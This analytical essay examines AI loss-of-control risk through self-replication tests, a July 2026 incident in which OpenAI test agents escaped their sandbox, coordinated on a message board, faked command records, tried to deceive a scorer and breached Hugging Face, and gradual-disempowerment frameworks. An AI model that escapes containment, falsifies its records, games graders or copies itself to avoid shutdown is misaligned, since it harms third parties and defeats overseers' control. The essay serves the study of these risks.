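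These scores count a task as passed if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the tries are independent, a model with about a 7% chance of success on each try has about a 50% chance of passing (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). This is a reasonable way to test whether an ability exists, but an agent in the real world may not get ten tries, because a failed attempt could alert someone.

In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that the models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete many steps in sequence undetected.

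If replication took four independent stages and a model had a 5% chance of passing each, it would complete all four about six times in a million attempts. At 60% per stage, it would succeed about 13% of the time. A twelvefold improvement at each stage would therefore make full replication about 20,000 times more likely, although the model would still usually fail.

### The Fudan experiments

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University tested the whole copying process instead of separate skills, and reached a much more alarming conclusion. They told two AI systems to each create a running copy of itself on the local device. Neither system refused in any trial. The one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and the one based on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10.

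In 2025 Pan and colleagues extended the test to 32 systems, with ten trials each. They report in their main results that 11 systems succeeded at least once, but give the number as nine elsewhere in the paper. Qwen2.5-14B, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded in 30% of its trials, and two larger models reached 70%. With only ten trials per system, a score of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%. But success tended to rise with a model's general ability (a correlation of 0.69), so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

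These results seem to conflict with tests by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which found that their own systems could do few of the tasks involved. Pan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how those companies set up their agents, and argue that the earlier tests hadn't brought out the models' full abilities. Pan's team used software that made the models plan several steps ahead. They also chose mostly models with published weights, because a copy of an agent that depends on OpenAI's servers would stop working as soon as OpenAI switched them off.

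The main criticism of the Fudan set-up is that it supplied most of what an escaping system would have to get for itself. In the main 2024 experiment, the original and the copy ran on the same device, so switching off that device would have stopped both. The 2025 experiment used a separate virtual environment on the same physical server, and the instructions included the credentials needed to access that environment. Pan and colleagues defend this by treating replication and getting resources as independent abilities. That is a reasonable test design, but the result therefore covers only the first part of the three-part condition.

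Whether the systems crossed a "red line" depends on how the line is worded. One version Pan and colleagues cite, from a statement by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, says that no AI system should be able to copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance. The systems copied themselves without assistance, but in the main trials a person had explicitly told them to.

The evidence on propensity is weaker. In the 2024 shutdown test, the researchers added code that ordered the system to replicate whenever someone tried to terminate it. In one 2025 case, the system copied itself without an order to replicate. It had read that it would be permanently shut down and replaced, and its instructions were to keep the system running and preserve its ongoing processes during the upgrade. Making a copy is one way to follow those instructions. The case illustrates how an ordinary-sounding request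 could lead to unintended replication, but it doesn't show that the system wanted to survive for its own sake.

### Replication under pressure

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) analyses each risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For replication, these are roughly the resources the agent can reach, whoever or whatever starts the copying, and the ability to copy. A green rating means routine deployment is acceptable with monitoring, yellow calls for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and red means development or deployment should stop.

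The laboratory tested 18 models across seven kinds of risk. For self-replication, it placed most of them in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow zone and none in the red. It defined replication as deploying a complete copy, including weights, code and the software needed to run them, onto other machines without human supervision. The zones are more cautious than the Fudan group's red line and, unlike it, indicate what a developer should do about a model.

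The laboratory's updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds a test of replication under repeated threats of termination. Agents must keep a service running smoothly while an automated process periodically shuts down parts of it to save resources. In the earlier test, an agent could keep the service available by expanding it in place.

Such tests come closer to measuring propensity, because nobody orders the agent to replicate. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which over half the models tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to a cluster of computers. But starting more instances is also a normal way to handle a heavy workload. Replication is worrying when an agent exceeds its quota or ignores an instruction not to expand, and counting new copies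 alone wouldn't distinguish these cases from ordinary maintenance.

### Copying across machines in 2026

Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, tested agents that, unlike the Fudan systems, had no authorised access to the target. The agents had to break in before they could install and start a model. A run counted as a success if the new copy responded to requests.

| Model the agent used | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
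|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |

The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model instead because they couldn't copy their own weights, which stay on their developers' servers. Claude Opus 4.6 was very good at setting up an AI system on a machine it had broken into, but it did not copy itself.

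The last column counts refusals as failures. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs, which considerably reduced its overall success rate. Refusals protect against misuse only while they are reliable, and anyone with a model's published weights can try to train the refusals away.

In the test, Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of the runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced a working copy in only 19%. Each target had a single easy weakness and no further defences, and Air and colleagues had provided machines powerful enough to run the model. Well-protected servers would be harder to enter, and many ordinary ones could not run a large model.

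They also tested whether copies could produce more copies. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of first attempts, 9% of attempts from a copied system and 6% at the third step. A copy running on stolen computing power has almost no expenses, so whether the population grows depends mainly on how many successful break-ins each copy makes before someone finds it. At a success rate of 6%, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average to produce one new copy. With one attempt a day, the population would grow slowly if each copy survived for 20 days and shrink if each survived for only 10.

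In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B passed through three targets in a row after a single instruction. The machines were in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and the chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. A company that took a day to notice the first break-in would have been too late to stop the third. However, each target was prepared in advance, so the demonstration doesn't show how quickly an agent could find suitable machines itself.

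*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) tested a narrower skill, writing a program that can replicate. Five of nine leading models wrote one whose copies also replicated, as did two of seven mid-sized models with published weights. None of the 18 smaller models run on local hardware did. The provider of Claude Opus 5.5 blocked the request. The ability isn't specific to one company's model, although writing such a program falls far short of finding the money and machines to sustain a population.

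### Does loss of control require replication?

Those who put replication at the centre of threat models argue that it defeats shutdown. METR argued that the harm from misaligned agents is limited while people can easily catch them and switch them off, and that replication removes this limit. Air and colleagues similarly point out that nobody can contain a spreading agent at a single point, since every copy has to be disabled. *The AI Risk Spectrum* goes further, saying that reliable autonomous replication could make the loss of control permanent, because monitoring a developer's service or shutting down its servers would no longer help.

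In 2025, *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that replication would require an AI system to handle tasks that take people weeks, while GPT-5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take people about 2 hours and 17 minutes. In May 2026, METR measured at least 16 hours, or about two working days, on the same measure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The comparison is rough, since a system might succeed by making many unreliable copies, but it suggests why success in a short test doesn't show that a system can replicate reliably.

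A population of AI copies could grow for months and then collapse when companies close the security holes it uses. The Morris worm collapsed this way within days. Permanent loss of control would require copies to keep finding new resources faster than people learn to cut them off.

However, a developer may already run thousands of copies of a system itself, as OpenAI did with the agents involved in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. That many instances can do a great deal of work, and possibly a great deal of damage, without the system ever copying itself.

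Copies that the developer started differ in that the developer can normally switch them off. But shutdown can also fail because a system persuades its operators not to do it, or because they depend on the system too heavily to switch it off. Passive loss of control doesn't require copying either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is therefore right not to treat replication as necessary for loss of control.

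Developers have also given replication less weight in their safety rules. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic originally listed it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category that no longer determines whether the company can release a model. These decisions are weak evidence about the risk, because a company may change its thresholds for practical or commercial reasons. But a model could now become much better at replicating without automatically triggering a company's strictest rules.

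Replication is most plausibly necessary on a narrower pathway, in which the developer tries to switch a system off, nothing prevents the developer from doing so, and the system keeps running anyway. Some instance must then be running where the developer can't reach it. One copy on an unknown server is enough for as long as the system can pay for the server or avoid detection, though a large population of copies makes the search harder and the harm greater.

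## Parallel copies in the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had launched for a test got out of their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, wrote the METR report. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details from their text.

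### From the test to the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent gets software with a known vulnerability and must exploit it to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block such work because it wanted to measure the most its models could do. The test environment had no direct internet connection, but the agents could install software from a shared package repository, and they used this access to get out of the environment.

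About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). Unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

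| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left one another requests for missing files in the repository during training runs; some reached the internet through it | One OpenAI team observed some of this |
| 26 June to 6 July | Gained administrator access to the repository during an ExploitGym run, then overloaded it | On 27 June, staff judged that the run need not stop; after the outage they rebuilt the repository and closed the flaw |
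| 8 and 9 July | Found another flaw, reached the internet and set up a new message board | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 10 July | Found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed online and shared them | |
| 11 to 13 July | Got Hugging Face's servers to reveal internal files, ran commands on them and gained administrator-level access to some systems | Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July |
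| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert went off, and the next day OpenAI connected its agents with the break-in |

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of runs, each with one agent working on one task. About 1,200 of the agents found the message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the programs that process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories.

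In fault-tree terms, the pathway looks roughly like this:

- break-in = attempts to cheat AND a route to the internet AND usable credentials AND flaws in Hugging Face's systems AND no intervention in time

Only the first condition depends on how the agents tended to behave. People could have removed any of the others without changing the model, and OpenAI had weeks to remove the last one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

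### What the agents were after

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their records and reject a flag they had obtained the wrong way, so they didn't simply submit it. OpenAI had set up no such check. According to METR, the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, but they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

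The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. METR examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 mentioned the scorer as a reason, and 89 mentioned task solutions or other agents' records. The main purpose was understanding the scorer for about 60 agents and finding solutions or records for about 30. OpenAI describes agents that were looking for solutions, but the two accounts overlap because most agents gave both reasons. METR relied on AI to sort the reasoning and didn't have time to check the results carefully.

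On either account, the agents did not aim to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Carlsmith's argument predicts something like this, since access to more systems helps with many goals, including passing a test. In 66 of the 100 cases, the reasoning also included a broader interest in credentials or shared infrastructure. But the agents may not have worked out for themselves that access is useful. OpenAI found that some training tasks had rewarded earlier versions for probing their environment in unintended ways, and that this probing became more common during training. The incident is therefore better evidence that training can produce this behaviour than that any capable planner will arrive at it.

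### The seven attributes

*Autonomy* was high. Some agents worked for days, and nobody approved their actions. OpenAI found that the longer agents were allowed to reason, the more likely they were to join the message board, so the length of unsupervised work mattered too.

The agents also showed considerable *generality*. Besides looking for security holes, they researched online, assigned work to one another and settled disputes. They introduced cryptographic signatures to guard against impostors. When direct access to a website was blocked, they combined ordinary web services to reach it.

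The agents' *operating speed* mattered more to Hugging Face than to OpenAI. The agents had administrator-level access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after they first ran a command on one Hugging Face worker. OpenAI took 12 days from when the agents first reached the internet to connect them with the break-in. OpenAI was slow because it didn't know what was happening, and slower agents could have gone unnoticed just as long.

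The break-in involved a very large number of *parallel copies*, but neither account describes *self-replication*. METR attributes the growth of the message board partly to further sets of agents that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. The agents installed a small control program on Hugging Face's machines, but it only relayed commands and results and was not a copy of the model.

The message board partly substituted for replication because it let an agent's work continue after its run ended. The agent that set up the board later passed its notes to a new agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget. The new agent then organised hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access to the repository.

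*Opacity* came mainly from a lack of monitoring. The agents wrote openly about cheating, and OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Some agents also learned to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. METR found these faked records in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all seemed to be small tests.

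The number of copies made the incident harder to understand even afterwards. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, and delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR acknowledges it can't rule out deception in the analysis.

*Access to resources* began with the computing power and shared repository that OpenAI provided. The agents used the repository to reach the internet, where they found other people's credentials and broke into a third party's cloud environment. They then attacked Hugging Face from that environment.

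### Removing one attribute at a time

Nobody has rerun the incident without one of these attributes, so nearly all of the following answers are inferences.

| Change | Would the break-in still have happened? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy: a person must approve any action outside the assigned task | Almost certainly not | Inference; in OpenAI's early experiments, an automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions |
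| Generality: the agents are good only at hacking | Possibly | Inference; the decisive steps were hacking, but the organising wasn't |
| Operating speed: the agents work at a tenth of the pace | Probably, on a smaller scale | Inference from the timeline |
| Parallel copies: only one agent runs | Uncertain | Inference; individual agents made the main discoveries, but built on others' work |
| Self-replication: the agents can't copy themselves | Yes | Observation; neither account describes any copying |
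| Opacity: staff see the agents' reasoning as it appears | Probably not | OpenAI's estimate, plus an inference that staff would have stepped in |
| Access: the agents can reach no shared service or outside network | No | Inference, but close to certain |

Speed was an aggravating attribute. At a tenth of the pace, the 13 hours would have stretched to almost five and a half days. Hugging Face shut the agents out about two days after they first ran a command there, so it would probably have stopped slower agents before they spread far.

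How much opacity matters depends on how people respond to what they see. By 27 June, OpenAI's staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and knew that agents were using the repository as a message board, but they let the run continue. Better monitoring might have led to the same decision, at least until the agents reached another company's systems.

Parallel copies are the hardest attribute to judge. Having many copies certainly made the break-in larger and probably made it more likely, but it is unclear whether the break-in required them. One agent found the Hugging Face credentials and later discovered how to read the servers' files, and another was the first to run commands there. An agent working alone for long enough might have managed all of this. But the first agent seems to have been following up a request on the board, and others had already broken into the cloud environment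 that served as a base. METR thinks the group achieved some things that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have done alone, but most of its examples concern the scorer and faking records.

### What copies add besides labour

A thousand agents that never communicate can do a thousand times as much work as one. If they communicate, each can also use what the others find. In the early hours of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. One of them then found a way to read files on its servers, a method all the agents could use. After another reproduced it, the share working on Hugging Face rose above 90%.

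The agents also divided the work. The agent that had inherited the notes sent hundreds of assignments, and some recipients passed on parts of theirs. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work traceable to this coordinator.

Sometimes an agent even gave up its own chance of passing. Normally an agent can't observe how the scorer works, because its run ends when it submits an answer. Several agents therefore set up small programs that would report to the board if the scorer touched their files. One report revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A lone agent could not have learned this way, because its run would have ended before the report arrived.

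Copies can also make the same mistakes. The agents' long effort to deceive the scorer was based on a false belief about how OpenAI had set up the scorer, and new agents picked up that belief from the board. The agents' moral judgements were correlated too. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. If each of 1,200 agents had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the probability that none would do so was about six in a million (0.99¹²⁰⁰). Either the chance was much lower than 1%, or whatever stopped one agent also stopped the others. Some agents noted that they had no obvious way to contact anyone, which would have affected all of them alike.

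The agents did sometimes restrain one another. One wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and put the idea to the board. Another vetoed it as social engineering, and the first dropped it. But these agents were using a hacked computer, so their checks on each other were selective at best.

Working in large numbers also caused problems for the agents. They overwrote each other's work, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal. Their numbers also made them easier to notice, and a single careful agent might have stayed hidden longer. Their heavy use of the repository caused the outage that led OpenAI to investigate in early July. According to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said his company soon realized from the many simultaneous and sometimes clumsy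 attempts that this was no ordinary human attacker.

### Rare behaviour in a large batch

More runs also give a rare behaviour more chances to occur. If a behaviour has probability *p* in each run and the runs are independent, the probability that it occurs at least once in *n* runs is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a behaviour has a 0.1% chance of occurring in each run, the chance that it occurs at least once in 1,200 independent runs is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%. A developer that tested the model 100 times would have only about a 10% chance of seeing it.

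The 1,200 agents in this incident were only those that used the message board. OpenAI had launched many more, so the table includes a batch of 20,000 as an illustration.

| Probability per run | At least once in 1,200 runs | At least once in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 70% | Almost certain |
| 0.01% | 11% | 86% |
| 0.001% | 1.2% | 18% |

Even one-in-a-million behaviours matter if there are millions of copies, as Amodei imagines. Such a behaviour would appear at least once in about 63% of batches of a million independent runs.

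The runs at OpenAI were not independent. Nearly all the agents on the board shared one model, along with any habits it had picked up in training. OpenAI found that the model had sometimes learned to communicate through improvised channels, so setting up a board may not have been rare for it. Agents had started another board about five hours before the main one, and the main board's founder apparently did not know about it. Many agents also faced the same impossible tasks and could reach the same repository.

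Shared causes like these correlate the runs, which can make a problem less likely to appear in any one batch but more serious when it does. Suppose a behaviour still has an average probability of 0.1% per run, but only because one test set-up in ten provokes it, with a probability of 1% per run. A batch of 1,200 runs that all use the same set-up would then have only about a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, but when it appeared, about 12 agents would show it on average.

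Communication between agents makes the difference even larger. In 1,200 independent runs, a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% would appear in 1.2 agents on average. If every other agent copied the first one to show it, the average would be about 840, because there is a 70% chance that at least one of the 1,200 would show it. The real agents didn't copy everything, but over 90% of the 533 that METR counted as active before and during the attack quickly joined it. A safety test that runs agents one at a time can estimate how often an agent starts such an attack, but provides little information about how many others will join.

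### Breaches with fewer agents

Other incidents show that a breach doesn't require a group of hundreds of agents like the one at OpenAI. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some as early as April. A malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

The UK AI Security Institute reported 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 test runs, or about 8% of runs. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. At 8%, a batch of only eight independent runs would have about a 50% chance of including at least one with an unsanctioned action. This rate can't be compared directly with the attack on Hugging Face, because an unsanctioned action is not necessarily a break-in.

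OpenAI's records also contain a smaller case. On 13 May, an agent in a training run used an exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file it needed. The agent already had internet access for its task, so it could misuse somebody's credentials without help and without exploiting a flaw first.

A breach can therefore happen without a large number of agents. Numbers probably matter more when the barriers are better, since more agents can look for a weak point and share it. Comparing these incidents can't establish that, because the models, tasks and safeguards also differed. A proper test would run the same model in the same environment with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, once with a shared channel and once without.

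### Loss of control or a failure of containment?

OpenAI describes the incident as misaligned behaviour in "an outlier scenario", caused by a chance combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. It emphasises that the agents ran without the safeguards in its commercial products. In its later experiments, adding the standard instructions and software from one of those products cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the original level. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* similarly treats the agents as poorly contained test-takers that used Hugging Face as a shortcut. On this view, the incident was a containment problem that OpenAI has since fixed.

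The Hugging Face attack was unusually large, but it is hard to call it an outlier because the behaviours involved were not unusual. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and training had reinforced some of the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

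Whether this containment failure was also a loss of control depends on the definition. It arguably was under the EU definition, because for several days OpenAI could not reliably direct agents whose activities it didn't know about. It doesn't meet the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, since regaining control was neither impossible nor, on the available evidence, extremely costly. On Apollo Research's scale it would be a deviation, as neither account suggests damage anywhere near $1.4 billion. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at close to zero in November. That view is compatible with calling the July incident a loss of control in the weaker sense.

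It also matters whose control is in question, as Chin and colleagues insist. OpenAI could end the runs but didn't know that its agents were attacking another company. Hugging Face, which could see an attack, could only lock the agents out because it couldn't end the runs.

OpenAI blocked the test the same day it made the connection. By 23 July it had shut down most of the work using that family of models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Much of the attack had ended before OpenAI intervened, and nobody has explained why. Around 01:30 on 12 July, more than a week before OpenAI knew about the attack, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them.

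## How the required attributes change between sudden and gradual loss of control

Chin models sudden and gradual loss of control separately in his 2025 paper on catastrophic AI risks, and the two pathways require different attributes. The Hugging Face break-in lasted days, and investigators could trace it to particular agents. People could also lose control over decades, without a break-in or any agent that disobeys its instructions.

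### Two risks on seven dimensions

Chin describes each risk on seven dimensions. He writes "variable" where a dimension could take several values or isn't central to the risk.

| Dimension | What it records | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause harm | Variable | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether AI does harm by succeeding at something people don't want or by failing at something they do want | Competent | Variable in the text, competent in the summary table |
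| Entity | Whether humans, AI or both cause the harm | AI | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether the harm comes from one agent or from several interacting | Single-agent | Multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether causes lead to harm step by step or through feedback loops and cascades | Linear | Non-linear |
| Reach | Whether the harm stays mostly with those involved or spreads to outsiders | Internalised | Internalised |
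| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | Variable in the text, first-order in the summary table |

These dimensions describe a risk, while the seven attributes describe a system or its deployment. The risk is intentional if a thief hijacks the invoice firm's agent and unintentional if the agent misreads a bill, but the agent's speed and opacity are the same in both cases.

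Two of the dimensions are similar to attributes. Entity is related to autonomy, because Chin places AI systems with different degrees of autonomy between purely human and purely AI causes. Polarity resembles the number of copies, but Chin counts a risk as multi-agent only if the harm comes from how agents affect one another, as much of it did at Hugging Face. A thousand agents that each make a separate mistake don't meet that definition. No dimension matches operating speed, self-replication, opacity or access to resources.

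Chin uses the dimensions mainly to choose safeguards. He suggests mapping how the agents interact for multi-agent risks, and using methods such as STPA for non-linear risks. An analyst has to look at the pathway itself to find out whether slower agents or fewer copies would help.

### From hazard to consequence

Chin reduces each pathway to a hazard, an event and a consequence:

- sudden: AI with superintelligent capabilities → AI creates bioweapons and builds drones → human extinction
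- gradual: AIs with general capabilities → AI displaces human labour → people lose autonomy, meaning power over their own lives

The sudden chain follows *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors. A developer builds and deploys a superintelligent system, which then acts in the physical world. According to Chin, the system can cause a catastrophe without intending to if it is competent enough to make and carry out plans that lead to one. He puts most safeguards at the start of the chain, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research.

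Chin concedes that some readers will find the exact route unrealistic. People who worry about a sudden takeover usually argue that catastrophe is the default result of building a misaligned superintelligence, and they rarely describe the physical steps. His historical precedent is the 1973 coup in Chile, in which the military overthrew an elected government that had increased its share of the vote six months earlier. The coup shows how quickly a covert group can seize power, but it needed many people to cooperate, so it fits a single-agent pathway poorly.

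In the gradual chain, AI becomes good at many kinds of work, companies use it widely, and people lose the jobs that paid for their basic needs. Safeguards are hard to place at the start because people want capable AI, so Chin places most of them later, at the stages where society adopts AI and where people's needs may no longer be met. His precedent is the Flash Crash, which took minutes but followed years in which trading firms gradually automated the market.

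Chin's text and summary table disagree on competency and order, which affects what the gradual pathway requires. If competency is "variable" rather than "competent", the pathway also includes cases where people lose control by relying on AI that does its job badly. "Competent" fits the scenario Chin chose, in which companies replace workers with AI that can do the work, but "variable" fits gradual loss of control in general. For order, "variable" seems better, because Chin's own example of a second-order effect, political breakdown after mass unemployment, could easily be part of a gradual loss of control.

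He classifies both risks as internalised in his text and his table, but this is hard to accept because human extinction would also kill people who had never used or built AI.

### Why institutions serve people

Chin bases the gradual chain on *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which begins with two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People deliberately steer these institutions by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions can't run without people.

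In the US, payment for labour is about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Companies make what people want largely because people have money to spend, and most people have money because employers need their work. Governments need workers to tax, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to invest in public education and extend political rights.

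Invented numbers show how a government's dependence on taxes from people's work could weaken. Suppose a government takes in £100 billion a year, £80 billion of it from these taxes. A strike that stops a tenth of people's work for a year costs the government £8 billion, or 8% of its revenue. Twenty years later, AI companies do most of the work, and revenue has grown to £400 billion, of which only £20 billion comes from taxes on people's work. The same strike now costs £2 billion, or 0.5% of revenue. People still have the right to strike, but the government can ignore them with little loss of revenue.

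Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which fund themselves from sources such as oil and depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports the mechanism but doesn't show that it always outweighs other factors. Norway has a large oil income and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil and it still taxes its citizens heavily.

They think AI differs from earlier automation in its breadth. A calculator did arithmetic, but someone still had to know what to calculate. AI could eventually do both, leaving displaced workers with no better job to move into. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to those that didn't. Employers also face minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes when they hire people, but few equivalents when they use AI. Expecting automation could speed it up, because fewer people would train for jobs they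 thought would disappear.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever, through government payments or shares in companies, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI businesses outbid them for land and energy.

A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, which would solve poverty in the short term. But citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would depend less on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because people who had lost influence over the economy would rely on keeping their influence over the state. Companies could spend some of their growing wealth on lobbying and changing public opinion.

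In Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual loss of control, every AI system could follow its instructions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise describes systemic risks as ones that don't require any single AI system to behave badly. Kulveit and colleagues still discuss misalignment, but mainly as a property of economies, cultures and states that no longer produce what people want. Their account is a more detailed version of what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control.

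### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a similar distinction between decisive and accumulative risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. Accumulative risk is a build-up of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse.

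She illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and attackers target power grids with networks of hijacked household devices. Each problem makes the others harder to handle. Society may recover from individual shocks, but it becomes more fragile until an event it could once have survived causes it to collapse.

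Chin defines gradual loss of control much as Kasirzadeh defines accumulative risk, with a critical event at the end. But the pathway he draws follows Kulveit and colleagues and has no such event. In Kasirzadeh's account, society collapses. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, it could keep growing and look prosperous while people lost their influence, so someone watching for a crisis would miss the loss of control.

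The two gradual pathways also depend on different AI attributes. In Kulveit and colleagues' pathway, AI must be able to take over most human work. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, much of the damage comes from deepfakes, surveillance and cyberattacks, which could each be carried out by separate narrow tools. Her scenario also includes people deliberately using AI to cause harm, although Chin classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional.

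### What each pathway needs

Chin doesn't say which of the seven attributes each pathway requires, so the table's answers are inferred from his sudden scenario and Kulveit and colleagues' gradual one.

| Attribute | Sudden pathway | Gradual pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Necessary, to carry out its own plans | Some is necessary, to reduce the need for human work |
| Generality | Necessary in one system | Necessary, but only across all the systems together |
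| Operating speed | Aggravating | Aggravating |
| Parallel copies | Aggravating | Many running systems are necessary, but they needn't be copies of one model |
| Self-replication | Aggravating, unless people could otherwise shut the system down | Not needed |
| Opacity | Necessary if people could stop a plan they saw | Aggravating |
| Access to resources | Necessary, whether people grant it or the system takes it | Necessary, and people grant it |

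The sudden pathway requires more *autonomy* than the gradual one, because the system has to pursue its own plan against people's wishes rather than just save labour. If checking an AI system's work took a person as long as doing the work, companies would need as many people as before. If one person could supervise 50 systems, companies would need far fewer people, even though none of the systems could act without supervision. Politicians who always followed an AI adviser could lose influence even if the adviser had less autonomy than these systems, much like the invoice firm's owner with the question-answering tool.

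*Operating speed* makes the gradual pathway worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI labour to be too fast and too extensive for people to oversee closely. They also expect culture to change faster, so harmful ideas could spread before people learn to resist them. But AI that works at human pace could still replace people if it is cheaper.

*Opacity* is similar. A government that ran on AI decisions too complex to review would be hard to hold to account. But even if every AI system in the tax example published a clear explanation of everything it did, the strike would still cost the government only 0.5% of its revenue.

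The two pathways require different system attributes, so a safeguard that blocks one may leave the other open. A kill switch, a ban on strongly autonomous agents and a reliable test for hidden plans could each block the sudden scenario, but none of them would block the gradual one, in which people can technically switch off every system but depend on the systems too heavily to do so. Guaranteed incomes and stronger democratic institutions might help against gradual disempowerment while doing little to stop a superintelligent system with a bioweapon.

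The pathways can also combine. A society that had already let AI run its factories and laboratories would have given a misaligned system much of the access it needed for a sudden takeover.

### Are breadth and wide adoption enough?

In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people could lose control without self-replication, secrecy or a single autonomous agent. Even if companies started every copy themselves, publicly announced every replacement of workers and bought thousands of unrelated systems from competing developers, people would still lose the influence they had because they were needed.

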